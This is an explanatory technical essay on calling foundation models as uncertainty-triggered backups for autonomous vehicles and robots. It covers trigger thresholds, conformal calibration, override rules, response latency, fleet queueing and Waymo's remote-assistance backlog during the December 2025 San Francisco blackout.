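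On a vehicle, calls to the foundation model affect one another. One reply about a trash can may settle its label for the next fifty frames, so a designer should count the benefit of each call over the whole encounter with the object.

The system has to decide whether to use the backup before it sees the backup's answer, so it can only estimate the gain. A plain confidence threshold uses only the primary stack's chance of being right, not the backup's. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this is enough if ranking inputs by the primary stack's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the backup. This holds, for example, when the backup is equally accurate on every input.

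Jitkrittum and colleagues found three situations in which relying on the first model's confidence alone to decide when to call the second can work badly. In one, the second model is a specialist that is good on some inputs and poor on others. A VLM that can name strange objects but can't tell whether a distant car is moving would be a specialist. In another, label noise means that neither model can do better than chance on some inputs, so calling the second model on them is wasted. In the third, conditions change after training, which can make the first model's confidence misleading. In all three, they got better results by training a small additional model to predict how much a call would help. A vehicle developer could do the same by running both models on labelled recordings and noting where only the backup was right.

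Chen and colleagues measure harm by the cost that the car's planner assigns to a path. Their *expected planning gain* is the average of

(J_base − J_resolved) / J_base,

where J_base is the cost of the best path through a cautious version of the scene and J_resolved is the cost once the uncertainty is gone. The average covers sampled scenes that differ in the positions of the detected objects. Before comparing the gain with its threshold, the system subtracts charges for the call and the expected delay.

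This calculation leaves out two kinds of harm. The first is harm from the backup's mistakes, which H₂ doesn't include because Chen and colleagues assume that a cloud answer that arrives in time is more accurate than the car's own. The second is harm from objects that the detector missed altogether. These are in none of the sampled scenes, so they can't add to the estimated gain from a call. The calculation also starts from a scene in which the car already keeps well away from uncertain objects, so the gain is mostly what the car would save by being less careful.

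They chose their confidence threshold of 0.8 separately. For each possible threshold, they added the share of unfamiliar objects that scored below it to the share of familiar objects that scored above it, then picked the threshold with the highest sum. The best value was 0.8 on the validation data and 0.75 on the test data, so the choice carried over fairly well. On the test data, a threshold of 0.8 flagged 61 percent of unfamiliar objects and raised no warning for 89 percent of familiar ones.

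However, the sum gives both shares equal weight no matter how rare unfamiliar objects are. If 10 objects in 1,000 are unfamiliar, these rates produce about 6 correct warnings and 109 false ones. The planning check can discard many of the false warnings before they become calls. A system without such a check should set its threshold based on how often unfamiliar objects actually appear and the consequences of each kind of error.

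### A test with UniAD and GPT-4o-mini

The closest published match to a perception backup triggered by uncertainty is *Uncertainty-Guided Enhancement on Driving Perception System via Foundation Models* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, October 2024), from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern University and Cruise, then a robotaxi company. The paper combined two models on recorded drives from nuScenes. The primary model was UniAD, a driving network that detects objects and tracks them between frames. The backup was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model that much stronger ones have since overtaken.

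UniAD gives each object a category, such as car or pedestrian, and an attribute, such as moving, stopped or parked. It also gives a confidence score for each. Yang and colleagues convert each score into a number G between 0 and 1, which they call a "probabilistic guarantee". The system then works as follows:

1. If UniAD's value, Gₚ, is at or above a chosen threshold T, the system keeps UniAD's answer.
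2. If Gₚ is below T, the system sends GPT-4o-mini images with a box around the object and asks it to choose a category or attribute from a list.
3. In a new conversation, the system asks GPT-4o-mini whether the box shows the chosen answer, yes or no. It converts the confidence of that reply into a second value, Gᵥ.
4. If Gᵥ is greater than Gₚ, GPT-4o-mini's answer replaces UniAD's. Otherwise UniAD's answer stands.

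An optional step uses earlier frames, because an object that is hard to see now may have been clear a moment ago. For each recent frame, the system multiplies the value for the object's label in that frame by the values for the tracking links that connect it to the present, then keeps the label with the highest product. Suppose the current label has a value of 0.40, but two frames ago the label had 0.95 and the two links since then have 0.98 and 0.97. The older label's product is 0.90, so the system keeps that label and may not need to query the foundation model.

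Yang and colleagues used 5,215 object predictions to calibrate UniAD's scores and twice as many queries to calibrate GPT-4o-mini's. They then tested the system on 82,647 predictions from 150 other scenes. When the system queried GPT-4o-mini about fewer than half of the objects, category accuracy rose from 90 to 93 percent and attribute accuracy from 75 to 85 percent. At the same query rate, using earlier frames improved attribute accuracy by more than 5 points.

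They also report results for T = 1, where the system sends nearly every object. These are the best accuracies it reached, and they don't come with any saving in calls:

| System | Category accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD alone | 90.4% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 96.6% | 87.3% |
| Combined, current frame only | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Combined, 3 earlier frames | 94.9% | 90.8% |
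| Combined, 9 earlier frames | 95.2% | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a 10 to 15 percent improvement alongside a 50 percent cut in queries. A 15-point gain appears only in this table, for attributes with three earlier frames, so it shouldn't be combined with the halved query rate.

The table also shows a weakness in the override rule. With only the current frame, the combined system was 3.3 points less accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone on categories and 2.9 points less accurate on attributes. Since the system was already sending nearly every object to GPT-4o-mini, it would have done better by always accepting the reply. With earlier frames added, the combined system beat both models on attributes. Going from three earlier frames to nine lowered attribute accuracy slightly, perhaps because a car that was moving nine frames ago may have stopped.

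GPT-4o-mini was better than UniAD on the full dataset, so even a poor trigger would have helped. Sending GPT-4o-mini a random half of the objects and always accepting its reply would give about 93.5 percent for categories and 81.5 percent for attributes. By comparison, the trigger and override test together seem to have helped with attributes but little or not at all with categories.

Some of the backup's failures involved objects partly hidden behind others. GPT-4o-mini described the object in front with high confidence because it was clear, and the system replaced a correct label with a wrong one. UniAD did worst and the backup helped most at night, so Yang and colleagues suggest that users could set a higher threshold then.

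The experiment measured the accuracy of labels on recordings and did not account for the one to five seconds that GPT-4o-mini needed to reply. No planner used the corrected labels, a step Yang and colleagues leave for future work. nuScenes also consists mostly of ordinary city traffic, so the results show that a general model could correct a driving network's everyday errors, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do so for rare objects.

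### The "probabilistic guarantee"

Yang and colleagues describe G as a lower bound on the probability that a prediction is correct. To calculate it, they collect the confidence scores of the *wrong* predictions in the calibration data and estimate their density, f. For a new prediction with confidence c,

G(c) = ∫₀ᶜ f(x) dx.

G(c) is the share of wrong predictions whose confidence was below c. It does not bound the probability that a prediction is right. Suppose a model is right half of the time, and its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both right and wrong answers. Then 90 percent of its wrong answers have confidence below 0.9, so G(0.9) = 0.9. But its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so predictions made at 0.9 are right only half of the time.

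The probability that matters also depends on the right answers. If a is the model's overall accuracy and g is the density of confidence among its right answers, then

P(right | c) = a × g(c) / [a × g(c) + (1 − a) × f(c)].

G depends only on f, so G(0.9) would still be 0.9 even if the model's true accuracy were 0.1.

The proof goes wrong where it treats a wrong answer with confidence of at least c* as equivalent to a right answer with confidence of at most 1 − c*. When there are only two possible answers, a model that assigns probability 0.9 to the wrong one assigns 0.1 to the right one, but this is a single mistaken prediction and doesn't show how often the model is right when it is confident.

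Yang and colleagues also checked the bound against their data. At each threshold, accuracy was higher than the average value of G. This is a weak test because an average can stay below overall accuracy even when the values for individual objects are far too high. In the even-spread example, the average of G over all predictions and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the false bound would pass.

The error has little effect on the trigger because G rises with confidence, so "call if Gₚ is below T" is an ordinary confidence threshold on a different scale. For the version that uses only the current frame, T is roughly the share of UniAD's mistakes that go to the backup. A threshold of 0.8 sends about 80 percent of them, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. The formula doesn't show how many correct predictions the system will also send.

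The damage is greater in the override test. Gᵥ and Gₚ each rank an answer's confidence among one model's own mistakes, but the test compares them as if they were probabilities of being right. Suppose GPT-4o-mini made only a few mistakes, all with confidence above 0.95. It would never have been wrong at 0.94, but an answer with that confidence would get a value of zero, and UniAD's label would stand. This may partly explain why the combined system did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

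A designer could compare the two models by measuring the accuracy of each one in each confidence bin, as is done when computing the expected calibration error. The calibration data already contain the right and wrong answers needed for this. The estimates would have sampling error, but they would directly estimate accuracy, which is the quantity to compare.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

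Yang and colleagues base their formula on *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that does provide a guarantee, but a different one. The standard version returns a set of labels instead of a probability for one label. In the simplest form, a developer takes n labelled examples that the model didn't train on and scores each by 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff, where α is the acceptable error rate. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

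With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A designer could make the trigger fire whenever a set contains more than one label, such as {barrier, trash can}. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces large sets.

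The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 scores, so it is at or below the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores at least 90 percent of the time.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all inputs, so sets with one label, or sets for objects in fog, can be right less often. This is a particular problem for a backup, which receives only the inputs that the trigger selects. Suppose a model's sets contain the true label for 900 of 1,000 objects, which meets the guarantee. If the trigger sends 100 objects to the backup, including 60 of the 100 failures, the sets are right for only 40 percent of the objects sent.

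Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to apply the same selection to the calibration data. A developer would run the trigger on the calibration examples, keep only those it would send to the foundation model, and calculate the cutoff from their scores. The guarantee then holds for selected inputs, as long as the selection rule doesn't depend on the order of the data. A fixed confidence threshold meets this condition. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) extends the idea to narrower conditions, such as coverage given that the rule selected a certain number of inputs. Selection shrinks the calibration set, so a trigger with a 5 percent query rate leaves only about 50 usable examples out of 1,000.

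Conformal methods can also limit the share of dangerous situations that a warning system misses, which is closer to what a trigger needs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver alert and a robot that grasps objects. The method guarantees that the system fails to warn in at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations, and it needs only about 1/ε examples of such situations.

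To set a confidence trigger with this method, a developer collects 19 mistakes by the primary stack and notes the highest confidence among them. The next mistake has at least a 19 in 20 chance of being no more confident than that, so a trigger that fires at or below this level misses at most 5 percent of mistakes on average. This is the valid form of the calculation behind G. In the even-spread example, however, the trigger would also send about 95 percent of the correct answers to the backup model, because confidence doesn't separate them from the wrong ones. A guaranteed miss rate doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that always gives a warning would meet it. Luo and colleagues therefore measured false alarms separately and found rates below 1 percent in many of their set-ups.

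A developer can instead fix the false-alarm rate, which requires only ordinary examples. Most earlier work on anomaly detection did this, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). Fixing the false-alarm rate keeps the number of needless calls to the backup predictable, while fixing the miss rate controls how many errors get through. A single threshold can't set both rates independently. Feldman and colleagues chose to limit misses. People watched a robot, such as a quadcopter flying towards a gate, and stopped the run when it looked unsafe. The system then warns whenever the robot comes close enough to a state where someone stopped an earlier run. The method can work with about 25 unsafe examples.

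The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and any one set may do better or worse, especially if it is small. With 19 independent mistakes and a 5 percent target, the chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 10 percent of mistakes is about 0.9¹⁹, or 14 percent. If a company calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every vehicle, a poor threshold affects the whole fleet.

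Failures can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that snippets from one drive depend on each other, even if each is exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from many different drives. Correlated missed warnings may matter little to an individual driver, but they matter to a fleet operator because many vehicles could fail in the same storm. Failures were not highly correlated in the two driving datasets that Luo and colleagues examined.

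The most serious limit of conformal calibration for a backup is that it assumes the calibration examples and the cases met in use are exchangeable. That assumption fails if engineers calibrate in summer and the vehicle drives in snow, or if a supplier changes the model behind the same interface. It can also fail if the system's own responses lead the robot into new situations. Feldman and colleagues therefore advise collecting examples from starting conditions that match those expected in use. But the main reason to have a backup is to handle objects unlike anything in the data, and calibration that controls how the trigger behaves on familiar inputs can't establish how often it will catch those objects.

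### What the system does with the answer

In the example with 1,000 objects, the system always accepted the backup's answer. Suppose the backup corrected 24 of the 30 errors it received but changed 14 of the 70 correct labels to wrong ones. It would then be right on 80 of the 100 objects, a net gain of 24 − 14 = 10. A perfect override rule would accept the 24 corrections and reject the 14 mistakes, leaving 26 total errors instead of 40. A real rule will also reject some corrections, as happened with UniAD and GPT-4o-mini, and its value depends on which model tends to be right when the two disagree.

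Counting errors is not enough, because missing a hazard is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose 20 of the 100 objects are hazards and 80 are harmless. The primary stack misses 6 hazards and raises 24 false alarms, while the backup misses 4 and raises 16. If the backup's label always replaces the primary stack's, the system makes the same errors as the backup.

Another rule is to *keep the more cautious label*, so that an object counts as a hazard if either model reports one. If the models make mistakes independently, the system misses 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2 hazards on average and raises 80 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 35.2 false alarms. It makes more errors in total than the primary stack alone, but far fewer misses. Compared with replacement, it avoids 2.8 misses but adds 19.2 false alarms, so it is the better rule if a miss is at least seven times as harmful as a false alarm. The advantage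 shrinks if both models tend to miss the same objects.

This rule requires agreement on which objects call for more caution, and that agreement doesn't always exist. A pedestrian may call for more caution than a signpost, but it is less clear whether a car should treat an uncertain shape as a pedestrian who might step out or a cyclist who might swerve. A wrong label can also mislead the software that predicts how the object will move.

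A designer can avoid this by letting the backup only add caution. The backup can't change the primary stack's label, but it may lower the speed limit, widen the safety margin or alert an operator, within fixed bounds. If it misses a hazard, the vehicle does what it would have done without the call. A false alarm causes some delay, and unnecessary braking still carries some risk, such as a collision from behind.

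Neither cautious rule can correct a primary stack that is too careful, but making that correction was the main benefit of the backup in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Under either rule, their car would have stayed stuck at the crossroads. Their system instead lets the cloud's path replace the planner's. Its checks on the new path can catch an impossible route, but they can't confirm that the cloud identified the object correctly.

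The last type of rule lets the backup *choose among vetted manoeuvres*. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, built such a system for a small autonomous vessel. After an alert, software marks the water in a camera image and generates short, straight paths. It discards any path that comes within 40 pixels of anything that isn't water, then draws up to 15 numbered paths on the image. A VLM picks one number, or zero to hold position. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot, and a human operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

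If the VLM's reply is late or invalid, or if no safe path exists, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator. In tests where Christensen and colleagues asked the VLM three times, the vessel also held position unless at least two answers agreed. They add that stopping a vessel isn't always possible and can increase the danger, so the default action depends on the situation.

The list limits the harm a bad answer can do. The VLM can't steer the vessel into a pier that the software has recognised, but it can still choose clear water that leads towards a diver. A dangerous path can also get onto the list if the software that marks the water mistakes a wet jetty for water. And because the list contains only forward paths, the VLM can't choose to turn around when that is the right response.

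| Rule | Backup wrongly reports a hazard | Backup wrongly reports no hazard | Can the backup clear a false alarm by the primary stack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the label | Needless braking or detour | Can erase a hazard that the primary stack had found | Yes |
| Keep the more cautious label | Needless braking or detour, and possibly a wrong motion forecast | No change from the primary stack's answer | No |
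| Add caution only | Lost time, within fixed bounds | No change from the primary stack's response | No |
| Choose among vetted manoeuvres | An unnecessary manoeuvre from the list | May choose a listed path towards the hazard | Only if the list includes carrying on as before |

A system could accept a new hazard from the backup at once, but require a second frame or a lidar reading before it lets the backup clear one. This keeps most of the protection of a caution-only rule and still allows a stuck vehicle to move again, though after a longer wait.

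All of these rules use the backup's answer unchanged. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that an inaccurate answer can be worth requesting if its errors are predictable. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts temperatures that are too high. Subtracting its usual error makes the forecast useful. Their method learns such corrections while it learns when to ask, and on four test streams it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

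A VLM that consistently overestimates distances could benefit from the same treatment. However, the method of Montreuil and colleagues predicts numbers and receives the true outcome after every round. It also assumes that asking doesn't change that outcome, which is reasonable for the weather. A car that brakes for a suspected pedestrian changes what happens next, and if it takes another route, it may never identify the object.

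## How long the answer takes, and what happens when many vehicles ask at once

An override rule is useful only if the backup answers in time to change what the vehicle does. Delay did no harm in the GPT-4o-mini experiment because the experiment used recordings. A moving vehicle keeps travelling while it waits, and when many vehicles share one backup, the wait can grow from seconds to minutes.

### Where the time goes

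The delay runs from the moment an object comes into view to the moment the vehicle can use the answer:

T = t(trigger) + t(encoding) + t(network) + t(queue) + t(generation) + t(parsing)

The trigger needs at least one pass of the primary stack. Waiting for three more uncertain frames to avoid false alarms adds 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second. If the backup model runs elsewhere, the image has to travel there and the answer back, and the request may wait in a queue. The model encodes the image as a long list of tokens, the units it works with, and processes them together with the question. It then generates its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Software parses the answer by extracting the label or manoeuvre and checking that it is valid. Parsing takes almost no time unless it fails, in which case a second request adds the whole delay again.

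*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings of these stages for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with ten billion parameters that writes a short chain of reasoning and then produces a trajectory. On a workstation graphics card, the model took 717 milliseconds in total: 87 to encode the images, 165 to process the prompt, 272 to generate about 16 tokens of reasoning, and 193 to compute the trajectory. On Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer small enough for a vehicle, it took 3.77 seconds.

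Much of that gap comes from memory bandwidth. To generate each token, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. Jetson Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, while a desktop graphics card reads 1,792, according to *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026). Ten billion parameters at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes, so each token takes at least 73 milliseconds on Jetson Thor, and 16 tokens take about 1.2 seconds. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the time for 16 tokens to about 0.3 seconds.

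Most of the delay in using a remote model can come from generating the answer rather than from the network. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) describe an experiment at the University of Leeds that streamed video from a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They ran the model in a distant data centre and on an *edge* server, one placed close to the mobile network's antennas. Moving the server closer gained little, as the average delay was 1,685 milliseconds with the data centre and 1,600 with the edge server. Generating the text took more than 85 percent of the edge delay, even with answers limited to 50 tokens. The two servers may have differed in hardware as well as location, so the 85-millisecond difference can't be attributed to the network alone.

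Output length matters much more. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several cloud models on the same task, choosing a path for a sidewalk robot from a marked camera image. The median delay was 1.7 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 8.1 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash used about 3,150 tokens beyond the prompt and the visible reply, presumably for hidden reasoning, while Flash Lite used seven. GPT-5 Nano, sold as a small and fast model, took 22 seconds.

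Measurements of driving models vary just as widely. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports times for two of them on Jetson AGX Orin, an older vehicle computer, before and after speeding them up. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 7.7 seconds for OpenEMMA on a desktop graphics card. It also lists AutoVLA at 1.1 seconds in fast mode and 10.5 seconds in slow mode.

| Where the model ran | Model | Delay | After optimisation |
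|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle computer (Jetson AGX Orin) | SimWAM | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Vehicle computer (Jetson AGX Orin) | DriveWAM | 5.1 s | 3.7 s |
| Vehicle computer (Jetson Thor) | Alpamayo 1.5 | 3.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Workstation card | Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.7 s | 0.15 s |
| Edge server | Llama 3.2, 11B | 1.6 s | – |
| Cloud | Llama 3.2, 11B | 1.7 s | – |
| Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 s | – |
| Cloud | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 s | – |

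The models did different tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Some published figures also don't measure how long an answer takes. For example, AutoMoT produces a new action every 37 milliseconds, but it reuses reasoning that it updates less often, so some actions are based on an older interpretation of the scene.

### What faster models give up

A designer can shorten the delay by using a smaller model, but in the Leeds experiment the smaller model was less accurate on some tasks. Qwen2-VL, with two billion parameters, answered in less than half the cloud model's time. On Robo2VLM, a set of questions about robot manipulation, it got 28 percent right, compared with 41 percent for Llama. On questions that Ahmad and colleagues collected with their own robot, it did about as well at detecting people and following instructions, but worse on spatial relations and on moving politely among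 people.

A small model can be worse than no backup. On difficult sidewalk scenes, the robot's own planner chose paths that were on average 1.64 metres from the human operator's path. The seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL replied in 2.7 seconds, but its choices were 2.27 metres off. Flash Lite was faster and 1.21 metres off, almost as good as Gemini 3 Flash at 1.16. A faster model is therefore not always less accurate, and a developer has to test each candidate on the intended task.

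The alternative is to keep the large model and remove wasted work. Li and colleagues reused the encoding of earlier frames, had a small network draft several reasoning tokens at once for the large model to check, skipped half of the steps that compute the trajectory, and stored most parameters in four bits each. These changes cut the delay from 717 to 151 milliseconds on the workstation card, and from 3.77 seconds to 944 milliseconds on Jetson Thor. When the model proposed six trajectories, the best one was 0.84 metres from the human driver's path, up from 0.77. With a single trajectory, the error fell slightly. In simulated driving, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, but the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

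Once generation is fast, other stages take most of the time. *MindDrive* (2025) uses a language model with only half a billion parameters, and encoding the images takes about 400 of the total 540 milliseconds, so shrinking the language model further would save little time.

None of these tests measures how well a compressed or distilled model handles rare situations, which is what a developer of a backup most needs to know. Li and colleagues evaluated their changes on 100 clips sampled at random from a driving dataset, so most of the clips will show ordinary traffic. Compression or distillation could erase some of a model's knowledge of burning cars and escaped livestock without lowering its average score on such a sample, because those cases hardly affect the average.

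### What the delay costs in distance

A vehicle at speed v covers v × T while it waits for the answer. If it then brakes at a steady rate a, it needs another v²/(2a) to stop. With firm braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road, the distances are:

| Speed | Covered in 1 s | Covered in 2 s | Covered in 8 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 11 m | 44 m | 3 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 28 m | 111 m | 16 m |
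| 100 km/h | 28 m | 56 m | 222 m | 64 m |

At 50 km/h, a car that waits two seconds for the model's answer and then brakes stops 44 metres after sending the query. At 100 km/h, it stops after 120 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled while waiting and quadruples the braking distance, so the wait accounts for most of the total in town and about half on a motorway.

These distances rule out using the backup for anything sudden. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the car reaches that point in 1.4 seconds, before most of the models in the table have replied. The same goes for a vehicle that cuts in or cargo that falls off a truck. The primary stack and its emergency braking have to handle these cases without the backup.

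Distant objects leave more time for an answer. When cones close a lane 300 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car has 236 metres, or 8.5 seconds, before it must brake. But the trigger and the backup must both be able to make out the object at that range. A trash can half a metre wide, seen from 120 metres by a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, is about eight pixels wide in the image. A VLM may well be unable to identify it, however much time it has. PlusAI's claim that its trucks can see a kilometre ahead is therefore more relevant to road layouts and large obstacles than to small debris.

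A slow vehicle covers less ground while it waits and can stop almost at once. The simulated car in the trash-can experiment drove at 6 metres per second, so it travelled 12 metres during a two-second wait and 3 more while braking. A delivery robot at walking pace or slower travels only a metre or two. A vehicle that has already stopped loses only time. *ParkSense* (2026) proposes having a VLM work out where a delivery driver should park while the vehicle is stopped at a red light. It estimates 6 to 12 seconds per answer on Orin-class computers, and at 8 seconds each, three answers fit into a 30-second red light.

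A designer also has to plan for slow answers. On a real robot connected by 4G, Peng and colleagues measured a median delay of 2.7 seconds and a range from 1.7 to 4.5, and attributed the variation mostly to the network. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 38 metres during the median delay and 63 during the longest. A planner can slow the vehicle early to allow time for the answer, but if it allows only the median delay, half of the answers will be late.

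### What a late answer is still worth

A late answer can still give useful general advice even if its details are wrong. If the model tells a robot to take the path to the left of a hedge, the coordinates it gives are out of date after three seconds, but the robot should probably still go left. Peng and colleagues built a system that discards the coordinates from a late answer and uses only the general advice.

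Their planner generates 64 possible paths for the next four seconds, five times a second, and scores each one. Software draws the 18 best on the camera image and a VLM picks one. When the reply arrives, the software shifts the chosen path to allow for how far the robot has moved and drops the part already behind it. It then compares what remains with the paths the planner has just generated, and adjusts their scores:

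new score = planner's score + λ × exp(−Δt/τ) × similarity

Similarity is highest for the path closest to the VLM's choice, λ sets how much influence the VLM has, and Δt is the age of the image the VLM used. On the real robot τ was 5 seconds, so the weight was 0.58 when the image was 2.7 seconds old and 0.37 when it was 5 seconds old. If the VLM gives no advice, the robot follows the planner.

In simulation, Peng and colleagues compared this blending with a robot that held the VLM's chosen path until the next reply. The success rate of holding the old path collapsed when the delay exceeded 2 seconds, and the robot almost never reached the goal at 4 seconds. Sending requests more often, without waiting for earlier replies, let the robot tolerate a few more seconds of delay, but success was still under 20 percent at 5 seconds. Blending kept success above 80 percent for delays up to 5 seconds.

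The simulation understated the risk of late answers. It replaced the VLM with an oracle, a program that always chose the best path at the moment of the request but delivered its choice late. There were no cameras or pedestrians, so nothing could happen during the delay to make a correct choice dangerous. The simulation therefore shows that blending copes with the robot's own movement, but it doesn't test whether blending copes with changes in the scene. Reducing the weight of older advice made results slightly worse in this test because the advice never became wrong.

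The trial on campus sidewalks is better evidence because real people walked in front of the robot. An operator had to take over 3.49 times per 100 metres when the planner drove alone and 8.15 times when the robot kept to the VLM's old path. Blending with a cap on the VLM's influence lowered the rate to 0.87. Much of this gain didn't require weighting, since the rate was 1.74 when the robot took the current path closest to the VLM's old choice.

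The trial covered only five routes. The robot's top speed was 0.5 metres per second, so it moved at most 1.35 metres during a typical delay. In that time, a car at 50 km/h would have passed the hedge, the pedestrian and perhaps the junction. Blending keeps advice about where to go useful for longer, but it doesn't help with a fact such as "that person is standing still", which may stop being true within a second.

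The robot also sent a request every second, whether or not its planner was uncertain. On routine scenes the VLM chose worse paths than the planner, and Peng and colleagues suggest, as a next step, calling the VLM only when the planner is uncertain. That would also reduce the load on the server, which would receive 60,000 requests a minute if a thousand robots each sent one every second.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

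Driverless services already use people as a slow, general backup that a vehicle calls when it is unsure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They answer questions and suggest paths but don't steer. Median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

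As with the VLMs, transmission accounts for a small part of the delay. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Markey's office on seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Outsiders therefore don't know the query rate or spare capacity of the backup already in use.

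On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's remote assistants received requests faster than they could answer them. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

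Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began failing around noon but caused the cars little trouble at first. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

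According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), people reported 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge had slowed both remote assistance, which is meant to keep cars from getting stuck, and the hotline, which is used to get stuck cars moved.

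Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since the cars could evidently handle most dark signals. But the software also determined when a car sent a request and what it did while it waited, which is why the shortage of assistants left cars stationary.

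### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a pool of helpers, human or artificial, can answer 120 requests a minute. A fleet of 500 cars normally sends 50 a minute, or one per car every ten minutes. In the simplest queueing model, with a single server and requests arriving at random, the average time from request to answer is

1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests the pool can answer per minute and λ is the number that arrive. At 50 requests a minute the average is 0.9 seconds. At 100 it is 3 seconds, and at 114 it is 10, although the pool can still keep up. Delays grow before demand reaches capacity because requests come in bunches.

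If a blackout makes each car send a request every three minutes, the pool receives 167 requests a minute, 47 more than it can answer. If the cars keep driving and sending requests at that rate, 470 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new one waits almost four minutes for an answer. Even if demand then returns to 50 a minute, the pool needs nearly seven minutes to clear the backlog.

If each car instead stops and sends nothing more until it gets its answer, the backlog levels off at about 140 cars, each waiting about 70 seconds. More than a quarter of the fleet is then standing still at any moment, much of it at junctions.

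Real queues can be worse than this. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival may free a car that has nowhere to go. Smith also suspects that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests can't cope once demand exceeds capacity, which would add to the delays. This was speculation about the blackout, but any pool that answers the oldest request first may spend its time on questions that no longer matter.

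Waymo's filing describes two changes that don't require more assistants. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross with fewer requests. In the example, this would greatly reduce demand, because most of the 167 requests a minute are the same question, which staff could answer once for the whole region. However, the cars would cross more junctions without checking with an assistant, and the marking works only for a kind of emergency that somebody has prepared for.

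Other operators reduce the number of vehicles that might need help, or plan for requests that go unanswered. Zoox told Markey that it will make fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are busy. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the trucking company says that a missing answer must not affect safety, so a truck that gets no reply carries out a fallback manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

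### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A quick answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

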